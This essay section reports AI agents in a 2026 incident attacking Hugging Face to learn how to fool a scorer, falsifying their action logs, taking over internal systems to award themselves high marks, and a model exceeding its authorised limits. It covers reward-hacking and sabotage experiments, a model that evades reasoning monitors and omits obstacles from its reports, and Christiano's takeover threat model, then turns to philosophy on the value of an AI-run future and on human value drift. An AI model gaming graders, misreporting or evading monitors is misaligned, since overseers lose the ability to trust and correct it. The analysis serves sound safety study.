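In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The report is worrying but also mildly reassuring, because OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model and gave up the release over it. Carlsmith worried that dangerous systems might still look attractive to use, but in this case the fault evidently made the model too unattractive for OpenAI to release.

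### What the agents were after

Whether these acts come from a stable goal depends on why the systems did them. In July, Fortune (2026) gave the natural explanation for the Hugging Face attack, that the agents were looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate thought the agent seemed to be finding out what it could do, rather cautiously, and wasn't trying to break anything.

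A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that many of the agents mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer in order to fool it. These agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible, so answers would have been little use to them. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company partly to get round this check, which didn't exist.

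The difference matters because an ability to fool the judge helps with every test, not just the one whose answers were stolen. Karnofsky described a similar danger, that training favours whatever convinces the person checking. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample also showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small trials.

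In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, however, whenever the agents wrote about tampering, they had the automatic scorer in mind, not a human reader. They also showed little interest in altering the written reasoning in which they planned the cheating, though a scorer with full access could have read that too. An agent trying to deceive people would have had good reason to alter that reasoning first.

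The agents' goal is surprisingly hard to identify. A desire for high scores explains a lot of their behavior, but some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help others cheat. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers who had little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had already spoiled its own chance of a good score, so it had nothing to lose, and its help could save hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues attributed this partly to a general inclination to help "peers".

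The agents may simply have treated messages from other agents much as they would treat instructions from a user. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. A researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents would act similarly here whether they wanted high marks, wanted the group to do well or were just doing what they were asked, but these motives would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

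The attack also faded quickly. By the morning of 12 July many of the runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. No one has shown that any agent carried the project into unrelated work. But the habit of cheating did recur, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. A habit that recurs under the right conditions is worse than a single lapse, but it is still far from a settled aim that would lead a system to seek the world's resources.

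The evidence is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't question the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had excluded two questions from the inquiry: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done anything worse. METR wants independent researchers to answer both after such incidents, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

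### What happens when training rewards cheating

Christiano offered an answer to the question about training in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He argued that AI developers were in "an escalating conflict" with the systems they build that could end in attempts to remove human control permanently. By then he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. The text appeared later that month as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).

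80,000 Hours (2026) summarises the argument that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's example was the July incident. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he said the agents discovered that cheating was the fastest way to finish, then realised they would lose marks if anyone found out, and that this set off the rest of the incident.

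This is simpler than his 2019 story about influence-seekers, whose good work hid some other goal. In the 2026 version, the system's only goal is a high score. A world devoted to high scores would be no better than Grace's universe full of firms that thrive on paper.

Experiments can test this explanation better than incidents can, because too many things happen at once in an incident. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, mentions controlled experiments in which models trained on real coding tasks learned to sabotage alignment research. The best known is reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

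MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew allowed such cheating, and rewarded it for passing. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. At about the same point, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When they asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers came with private reasoning about how to appear safe.

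Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted by itself. Of the examples in this section, this comes closest to a stable unwanted goal, because the bad tendency spread beyond the tasks that had produced it and partly survived an attempt to remove it. However, the researchers had deliberately made cheating likely, and the model didn't sabotage the software in the other 88% of cases.

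They also found that if the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. So the cheating alone doesn't seem to cause most of the wider misbehaviour. The model appears to learn something about what sort of system it is from doing something that seems forbidden.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. These answers included praise for dictators and malicious advice (BetaKit, *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, 2025). The effect disappeared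 when the users in the training examples said they needed the flawed code for a computer security class.

Both experiments show that a narrow fault in training can have broad effects, which weakens Thorstad's argument that models trained on text about nearly everything are unlikely to go badly wrong. But they don't show that these effects are part of a plan, since praising a dictator and giving someone dangerous advice don't serve any common purpose. They look more like the behaviour of a model that has started playing a villain, which more training might change.

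### Whether developers can train it out

Some companies seem to have had success at making their models cheat less. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, published figures in December 2026 on how often current models cheat in 25 scenarios. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

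| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest. This suggests that modern training doesn't inevitably produce models that cheat, and that cheating doesn't simply increase with ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models. How a developer trains its models evidently makes a great difference. The lowest rate came from the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face five months earlier.

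The same model is good at telling when someone is testing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

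Mowshowitz concludes that such tests are becoming more misleading, so an unchanged score means OpenAI's models are behaving worse. He may be right, but a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it. Most people who drive carefully past police cars also drive fairly carefully elsewhere. The omissions in the model's reports are stronger evidence of unwanted behaviour. They are minor, but they make its work look better than it is, as one would expect from a system that has learned to please whoever marks it.

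In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do research on alignment, had mitigated all ten failures it had picked as targets. This supports Shulman's view that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the remaining faults. But ten is a small sample. Even if the ten had been chosen at random from all failures, a method that worked only 74% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of mitigating all of them. And they can't have been chosen at random, because someone had to know about each failure to pick it, and Karnofsky's argument is about failures that nobody has found.

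In a system card of September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". The company was assessing its own model, but it had examined the model far more closely than any outsider, and the rating is easy to believe. The rating is also compatible with almost everything Christiano said, because it covers a particular model under the safeguards Anthropic uses now, while he worries mainly about models that don't exist yet.

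Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, a few days after the lectures, that removing opportunities to cheat and building better graders would help with the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Low rates of cheating in 2027 would therefore fit his view and the optimists' equally well; the two sides differ about tasks that people can't check.

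### How close any of this came to control

El Diario de Sonora reports Christiano as saying that the agents in the July incident effectively took over parts of OpenAI's internal systems in less than a week and began giving themselves high marks. This takeover was small and brief, but it gave the agents control over their own evaluation.

The agents' control didn't last, because they depended on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could end their runs. By 26 August the company had published a plan to secure its research systems and monitor its agents' reasoning. Human institutions still made every important decision. None of the other cases came closer to lasting control, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public.

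Christiano nevertheless thinks that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are very large differences, but Christiano argues that a more capable system that started the same way might go on to attempt a takeover. If it is trying to get a high score, and people might lower that score, it has a reason to prefer that they are distracted or that the tools they use to check on it stop working. He asked what the same kind of failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028.

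There is no sign that any of these cases directly reduced the value of the long-run future. Christiano told reporters in October that the harms so far were "very small-scale", though similar failures in much more powerful systems might be irreversible (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, 2026). One of the investigators of the July incident, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", and it could even improve the future's prospects if people act on the warning.

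Whether a system has reason to seek power depends largely on how long it pursues a score. An agent whose goal is to pass one test has no use for power once it has the mark, and taking permanent control of the world would be an extremely inefficient way to get it. An agent whose goal is to keep its marks high, or that works for months on a project with no clear end, has much more to gain from making sure that nobody can interfere. Ngo and Christiano had left their disagreement unresolved on this point, and the agents of July 2026 worked for days at most, so their behaviour doesn't settle it.

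## How much value a future run by misaligned AI would keep

If AI systems with unwanted goals gained lasting control, the size of the loss would depend on what they did with the world. Carlsmith gave a 5% chance that such a takeover would not be an existential catastrophe, because the machines might create something valuable. Others put that chance much higher, and a few doubt that the future would be worse at all.

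### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic argument for a severity close to 1 in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to improve their morality. He would still be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and enjoy pleasures he couldn't understand. He thinks the future will look something like that if things go well, and will be dull if they go badly.

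Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI that had to act well without observing humans any further would need a large amount of information about what is good, and that no short rule such as "maximise pleasure" could replace it. Fragility is the additional claim that an AI could have nearly all of this information and still produce a worthless future because of one omission.

A mind that wanted everything people want except variety would find the best experience available and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether anything real lay behind them, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that values everything except conscious experience, so that it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He admitted he didn't know whether this was possible.

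Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would judge endless repetition by its own goals, in response to the common objection that it would surely notice that such repetition is pointless. An agent that doesn't know which of its options is best has good reason to try several, but less reason as it learns. Most possible agents would explore for as long as it helped them achieve their goals, then repeat the best thing they had found. People keep wanting novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to give them a feeling of boredom.

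In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, and nothing anywhere is happy about it. They doubt that an AI making tiny titanium cubes, or pursuing a thousand alien goals, would need consciousness for most of its work. Deep Blue played chess well without feeling pleasure or pain, and they expect that more capable machines could also work without them.

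They call this a guess. If they had to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence cares about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. They also think that filling the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure would be a tragedy compared with the varied lives people might have chosen.

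This is compatible with a high severity. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the machines fill the future with simple happy minds, and that such a future is worth a tenth as much as the baseline. If everything else they might do is worth nothing, the future keeps 3% of its value on average, and the severity is 0.97. For someone who thinks simple happy minds are worth as much as people, the severity is 0.7.

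### How the parts fit together

How much value such a future keeps depends heavily on how the parts of value combine. We could score a future from 0 to 1 on ten things, such as consciousness, happiness, variety and contact with reality. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the other keeps 90% of the value if value is the average of the scores, but none if it is the product. With a product, small shortfalls on every score also remove most of the value, since ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

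Consciousness seems to act as a multiplier, because it is hard to see what the other scores would be worth if nobody were conscious. It is less clear that variety does. A trillion people each living through the same wonderful afternoon would be a waste of a galaxy, but many people would deny that it was worth nothing. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith relays Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky picked rather particular errors. Yudkowsky wrote that only some omissions would destroy everything, although elsewhere he has suggested that almost any change to a precise description of worthwhile happiness would quickly reduce its value.

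Adding something to a complete set of values is much safer than leaving something out. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U is the complete set and W is a taste for paperclips that can never contribute more than one point. If the best possible future scores 1,000 on U, the AI will never choose one that scores below 999, because paperclips can't make up for a loss of more than one point. *On the fragility of values* uses this reasoning to conclude that human values are fairly robust once they have been fully specified, and that specifying them is the fragile part. This is only mildly reassuring, since an AI trained towards the wrong goal may well have left something out.

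An AI could also produce valuable things without aiming at them. One commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Minds that feel something could similarly be a by-product of making paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks valuable things appear because somebody who values them acts to create them, and much of the disagreement over how severe the loss would be is about how often that is true.

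The errors also matter less if people can still fix them. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that he once thought an AI system would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it mostly needed to respect people's short-term wishes well enough that they could stay informed and change course later. If such a system left variety out of its plans, the problem would be minor because people would object and could correct it. But this hope depends on people staying in charge, and after a takeover they could no longer correct what the AI systems had left out.

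### The same argument about other people

Carlsmith's main worry about the fragility argument is that it seems to prove too much. He reconstructs it in a general form known as extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of goals may favor the same choices in ordinary life because the range of options is small. An agent powerful enough to rearrange galaxies has a much larger range, and the best option by one set of goals may be no better than a random option by the other.

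Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then they split, and one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But Alexander suggests that if people took these theories to their extremes, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while some religious believers would spend eternity singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

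This reasoning applies to people as well as to AI. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experience forever, or with a life in an experience machine. Judging by Yudkowsky's examples, they would ruin the future almost as thoroughly as an AI that maximizes paperclips. Similarly, utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible have a lot in common with those who want as little suffering as possible, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

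Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to expect the worst of AI in particular, but Carlsmith thinks these reasons also apply to people. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a messy tangle whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts, but human minds are a messy tangle too. Yudkowsky says reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so a mind that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any goals, but that would be equally true of a person.

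Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves after a book has slightly changed their minds. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and doesn't think Yudkowsky does either. He offers it as a challenge, and says a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to explain where the argument goes wrong.

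There are two main ways to explain it. Perhaps small differences in goals don't do so much damage, in which case an AI with roughly decent goals might also run a fairly good future. Or perhaps people would come to agree after enough reflection because they share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, while an AI without these would not come to agree with them. If the second explanation is right, an AI takeover would still be very bad. Carlsmith calls this explanation a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. It seems somewhat plausible, but it is hard to say how much a common upbringing would help people agree after a million years of reflection.

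Someone could also accept the bleak conclusion, but then the baseline would be close to zero, and there would be very little value for AI to destroy.

Carlsmith suggests that the trouble comes largely from imagining one agent with total power. People have never had identical goals, and they get along partly because nobody has that much power. One reader objected that anyone who fears powerful strangers with different goals should also oppose population growth. He didn't think he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though his share of power would be larger. He also doubted that 80 billion agents would be worse, even if 90% of them were AIs, as long as they weren't warlike and didn't unite against humans.

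That is a good argument for living alongside AIs with different goals, but it is less helpful once they have taken over, the case considered here. Carlsmith doubts that a universe divided between staples and drawing pins would be much better than one full of paperclips.

### Lizards and other successors

Christiano uses a thought experiment to separate whether a future is human from whether it is good. In it, humanity dies out and intelligent life evolves again on Earth, perhaps a hundred million years later. These creatures, which Christiano and Wiblin call lizard people, would share no language or culture with humans, and nobody would have designed them to care about what humans wanted.

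Christiano wanted to leave the lizards a message. He told Wiblin and Harris that people could bury a huge amount of information, beginning with pictures and simple definitions, under a landmark that would survive. The message might explain technology and how to set up institutions that don't kill everyone, and warn about the dangers of AI. Christiano first imagined a budget of $10 million and later thought $100 million more realistic. Wiblin recalled Christiano's estimate that the message might raise the lizards' chance of survival by one percentage point, which would make it a respectable way to reduce existential risk.

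The project makes sense only if a lizard civilisation would be worth a good deal. If it would be worth half as much as a human one, raising its chance of survival by a percentage point does half as much good as doing the same for a human civilisation in the same position. If only the descendants of humans can create anything of value, the money is wasted. The warning about AI also suggests that Christiano would rather have the lizards inherit the Earth than any machines they might build by accident.

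He took up the comparison with machines in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* It describes an admittedly implausible plan in which people simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce an intelligent species. When its civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. The new species isn't aligned in Christiano's sense, but it might be kind, curious and fond of its friends, and its makers could study it first to see whether it would be generous in their position. Christiano thought some people might reasonably prefer this to a serious risk of extinction.

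In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano disagrees with the many people who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He argues that they are thinking of AI as children, when it would be just as accurate to think of it as corporations. Children grow up with interests of their own that their parents can often admire, whereas an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing a machine's version of profit.

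The essay also distinguishes between caring about an AI and being glad for it to get what it wants. People should treat dogs kindly because dogs can suffer, but it doesn't follow that dogs should decide the future. An AI might also have feelings that matter and still want something worthless. Christiano thought that what an AI wants matters more for the long-run future than what it feels. In 2018 he guessed that deciding which AIs would make good successors was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

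Lizards would not obviously make better successors than machines. They would have evolved, probably with offspring to protect and neighbours to deal with, so they might have come to value some of the same things as people for the same reasons. Present-day AI systems have no such history, but unlike the lizards, they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The comparison depends on whether good values come mainly from the pressures that shape a mind or from what it learns afterwards.

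### Machines with lives of their own

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the fullest case that a future run by misaligned AI could still be valuable. Barnett takes the view of a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing or preference satisfaction of all beings, human or not. If AIs count morally and their preferences are satisfied, it makes no difference by this standard that humans don't share those preferences. He concludes that making AI share human preferences could be good or bad for a total utilitarian, and may well be roughly neutral.

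Extinction caused by AI would be quite different from extinction caused by an asteroid, because an asteroid would leave nobody behind, while the AI systems would probably build a civilisation that spread through space.

An obvious objection is that the AIs in that civilisation might not be conscious. Barnett replies that a being with a strange goal can still have a rich inner life. A man who longs for an expensive wristwatch has a goal no nobler than making paperclips, but he enjoys getting the watch, and a machine might enjoy making paperclips. Barnett also thinks consciousness probably arises easily in complex minds. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each lineage, it may not be very unusual among complex minds.

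The octopus is decent evidence that animals under pressure to survive tend to become conscious, but weaker evidence about machines that can redesign themselves. *Losing the Future* notes that some enthusiasts once insisted that copying a human brain neuron by neuron was the only realistic way to build AI, and they were wrong. If engineers keep finding new ways to do what brains do, they may find ways that involve no feeling. An AI that starts out conscious might also remove its consciousness if that made it more efficient. Neither side knows which physical processes produce experience, so confidence either way seems premature.

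Aligned AI might still lead to more happy minds if people want to create them and AI systems with other goals don't. Barnett doubts that people want this very much, and he expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Few people are total utilitarians. They breed billions of animals mainly to eat them, and most would rather preserve a forest than replace it with data centres full of contented digital minds. AI systems trained on human writing will probably pick up many human ideas about value, even if their preferences don't match ours, and some could be more utilitarian than people are.

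One commenter on Barnett's post argued that nearly all the value in either future would come from somebody deliberately trying to create it. Ten billion wealthy people enjoying themselves would use resources much less efficiently than someone trying to create as many good lives as possible. So it may not matter much that most people are selfish, provided some are not. If 90% of people spend their wealth competing for prestigious addresses on Earth, the other 10% could cheaply buy most of the computing power in space and use it to create good lives.

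The commenter expected that thoughtful people, after long reflection, would agree with each other much more than with AI systems. He thought current training would probably give an AI system that seized power rather messy and specific goals. Even if it wanted to create good experiences, its idea of a good experience might differ so much from his that each unit of computing power produced a hundredth as much value by his standards.

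Barnett answered that happiness an AI selfishly creates for itself is as valuable as happiness it creates for others. He also thought that a huge population of poorer AIs might do better by utilitarian standards than a small population of extremely rich humans. The commenter doubted that AI systems would want experiences for themselves, since training seems more likely to make them want certain outcomes in the world.

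Rohin Shah proposed a toy model in the same discussion. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use roughly human moral concepts, including his own. Humanity holds a thousand of these, and the AI systems hold a thousand chosen at random. Shah knows that his values are among humanity's thousand because he is human, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they are among the AIs'. If each set of values gets an equal share of the resources, his would get a thousandth of the resources in a human future and, in expectation, a millionth in an AI future.

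The figure of a thousand is invented, but the reasoning holds for any group much smaller than a million. It is a good answer to the idea that ignorance about AI values makes the two futures equally promising, because people who want to fill the universe with happiness know that some humans agree with them. However, in the model, values that are merely close to Shah's are worth nothing, which assumes a strong form of fragility. The model also assumes that the AIs' values are drawn at random, but developers might make a match more likely by training their systems on utilitarian writings.

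### Keeping one per cent

People might also survive a takeover and keep a small part of the universe. Suppose they keep 1% of the resources they would otherwise have had, and use that share as well as they would have used the whole. Suppose also that nothing the AI systems do with the other 99% has any value, good or bad.

If value is proportional to resources, the future keeps 1% of its value. A total utilitarian would see it roughly this way, since ten times as many galaxies can hold ten times as many happy people. But someone who mainly wants people to have long, interesting lives in a flourishing civilisation may think the first few million galaxies provide nearly all the value.

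One simple formula for a curve of this kind is

value kept = s × (1 + h) ÷ (s + h)

where s is the share of resources that people keep, and h is the share that would be enough for about half of the total value. Keeping everything gives a value of 1, and keeping nothing gives 0. The table shows what happens when people keep 1%. The last column gives the expected loss, as a share of the baseline, if the chance of this takeover is 20%.

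| Share needed for about half the value | Value kept with 1% of resources | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.49 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 18% |
| Value proportional to resources | 1% | 0.99 | 19.8% |

The expected loss from the same takeover, at the same probability, could be almost a fifth of the future's value or less than a fiftieth. Only the bottom two rows would support even the weak reading of the claim.

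One per cent is generous, though. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a few billion galaxies are reachable from Earth, so 1% would be tens of millions of them. If three billion are reachable and people keep one, the formula gives less than a millionth of the total value, even in the top row. The curve would have to level off extremely early to make up for that loss, and someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy is about as good as things can get would say that it does.

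The machines' share may also have some value. If they create value at a hundredth of the human rate, as the commenter on Barnett's post thought possible, their 99% adds about one percentage point in the proportional case, doubling the total to 2%. At a tenth of the human rate, it would add nearly ten points.

People might keep nothing, because an indifferent AI has no reason to set aside even a small share for them. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view that they would also be too weak to bargain for one.

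Even a slight concern for people could change this, if the value people get from resources levels off. Suppose an AI gives 99% of its concern to paperclips and 1% to human wishes, where the value of paperclips is proportional to resources and the value of human wishes follows the top row of the table. The AI does best by its own standards if it leaves people about 0.2% of the resources, because the first small share does them so much good. That share is enough for 69% of the value they could have had. If human value were also proportional to resources, the same AI would leave people nothing, since turning any galaxy into paperclips would serve its goals better.

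So a machine that had picked up a little concern for people from its training might leave them fairly well off by one standard and destroy almost all of the future's value by the other. Nobody knows whether training tends to produce even this much concern, or whether the machine would care about what people really want. It could care slightly about people and still harm them, as collectors do when they kill butterflies to keep them.

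Trade could also add value to the machines' share. A comment on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* imagines a deal between two advanced civilisations with unrelated values. One agrees to build its computers in a shape the other finds beautiful, and the other agrees to run its machines in a way that makes them joyfully conscious. Each gives up very little and gets something it values enormously. Such a deal only works if both parties can keep what they have, so it offers more hope if humanity has some aligned AI on its side than if it has lost everything.

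The future might have value even without a deal. *Paperclips can't fight back* argues that competent agents with many different kinds of goals would have reason to spread diverse individual intelligences through the universe. That would rule out the most monotonous futures, but those intelligences might not feel anything or enjoy their lives.

### Whose standard

Comparing two futures shows how the choice of standard affects severity. In one, every human dies, and trillions of happy machines spend the next billion years on a hobby no human would find interesting. In the other, everyone now alive lives on in comfort with 1% of the resources, and machines that feel nothing use the rest.

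The future with living humans is far better by the standard of what people want now. Most people want to stay alive and want their children to do well, and the happy machines would be little comfort to anyone whose family had died. People have few wishes about distant galaxies, so losing them might barely matter to them.

A total utilitarian would probably rank them the other way round, because on that view the machines' happiness counts as much as anyone's and there is vastly more of it. This future might even be better than the baseline, which would make its severity negative. Barnett sees the attraction of this view but doesn't rely on it alone. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone then alive would die, and adds that billions of people will die of ageing over the coming decades anyway. He rejects the view that the human species matters beyond the individuals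 in it, because he thinks that view discriminates by species.

Others openly hold a similar view. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they do so more slowly and there is less total value. It compares replacement by AI to an alternative history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but from the chimpanzees' point of view this is nothing like evolving into humans.

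If we judge by what people would want after reflection, the answer depends on how reflection would change them. They might come to approve of the happy machines if it made nearly everyone impartial, but not if it left them attached to their own descendants. Carlsmith's challenge applies here too, because different people may reach different answers after reflection, in which case there is no single figure for severity.

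A standard independent of humans would avoid this problem if anyone could establish what it was. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky's reply in *Value is Fragile* would be that people can recognise a sadist's preferences as bad only by using other human values. He thinks any standard for improving on human morality exists physically only in human brains, so a machine without that standard has no reason to improve in a direction people would call better.

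Even if moral truths exist whether or not anyone believes them, an AI could identify them correctly and still not act on them. An AI whose goal is to make titanium cubes could work out exactly which futures are good and go on making cubes.

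## The comparison with value drift among humans

How bad an AI takeover would be depends on what people would otherwise have done with the future. Those who expect a takeover to destroy nearly all of the future's value usually assume that human descendants would keep roughly today's values. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejects that assumption. He argues that human values have always changed, mostly without anyone choosing the changes, so anyone who fears AI because its values might become strange should fear distant human descendants for the same reason.

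With the invented numbers used earlier, a takeover reduces the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.05, a loss of 90%. If human values would drift so far that the human future is worth only 0.1, the same takeover destroys half of that value, and if the human future is worth 0.05, it destroys none. With a 20% chance of takeover, the expected losses in these three cases are 18%, 10% and zero percent of the human future's value.

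### What value drift means

LessWrong's reference page *Value drift* defines the term as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways nobody intended. Marisa Jurczyk's *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (2019) reports definitions ranging from any change in values to, more narrowly, a person becoming less motivated to help others. She thought the narrow kind was almost certainly bad and was less sure about the broad kind. Hanson's argument needs the broad sense, which covers any change over time in what a person, a society or a line of descendants values, whether or not the earlier holders would approve.

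LessWrong lists posts on value drift from as early as 2013, but philosophers were studying it decades earlier. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel describes five kinds of value change that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished more than fifty years ago, with technology particularly in mind.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition or abandonment | A society takes up a value or drops one | People stop worshipping the gods of their city |
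| Redistribution | More people, or different people, come to hold a value | A taste for foreign travel spreads from aristocrats to clerks |
| Rescaling | One value gains importance relative to another | Romance comes to matter more than duty to family |
| Redeployment | People apply a value to new things | Citizens extend legal equality to former slaves |
| Restandardisation | People change the measure of success | A house without running water stops counting as comfortable |

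Some changes in human values are more alarming than others. When a society abolishes slavery, it may be applying an old value to more people, and some of its ancestors might have approved if someone had explained the change to them. It would be more alarming for a society to stop caring whether anybody is happy, because it would be abandoning a value its ancestors considered nearly essential.

### The argument in five steps

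Hanson made the argument in a blog post and returned to it in recorded conversations with Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, condensed the conversations, editing and paraphrasing as he went. The argument has five steps:

1. Human values have changed greatly.
2. Competition, chance and new technology caused most of the change, and reflection caused little of it.
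3. Values will go on changing even without AI, and the change will speed up.
4. Distant human descendants may therefore differ from people today as much as AI systems would.
5. So there is no special reason to fear AI.

The fourth step depends on claims about both machines and people, which Carlsmith separates in *Does AI Risk “Other” the AIs?*. Hanson expects future humans to be stranger than most people imagine. He also expects AI systems to be more familiar, because companies will design them to fit jobs and social roles humans now fill. He therefore expects laws and incentives to restrain these systems much as they restrain people.

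Carlsmith thinks the claim about AI needs more support, because a system can fit into an office without sharing its colleagues' goals, and laws may not restrain machines that hold most of the weapons. He finds the claim about humans more interesting, and most of the dispute is about it.

Hanson also thinks people fear AI more than they fear their descendants because the idea of very capable and very different machines sets off "our general fear-of-difference heuristic". He doesn't consider hate and intolerance too strong as words for the result. Carlsmith replies that the people most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, don't care whether a mind runs on silicon and are generally happy to care about the welfare of machines that can feel. Some differences also deserve fear. For example, it isn't bigoted for Bob's neighbours to worry if he likes murder and is about to become powerful.

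### How much values have changed

Hanson gave Mowshowitz a list of things that would upset a visitor from the ancient world. People today have abandoned the visitor's gods and stopped honouring family lineages. They talk back to their elders, indulge themselves, put romance ahead of family, sleep with more people, and treat nature as something to command and destroy.

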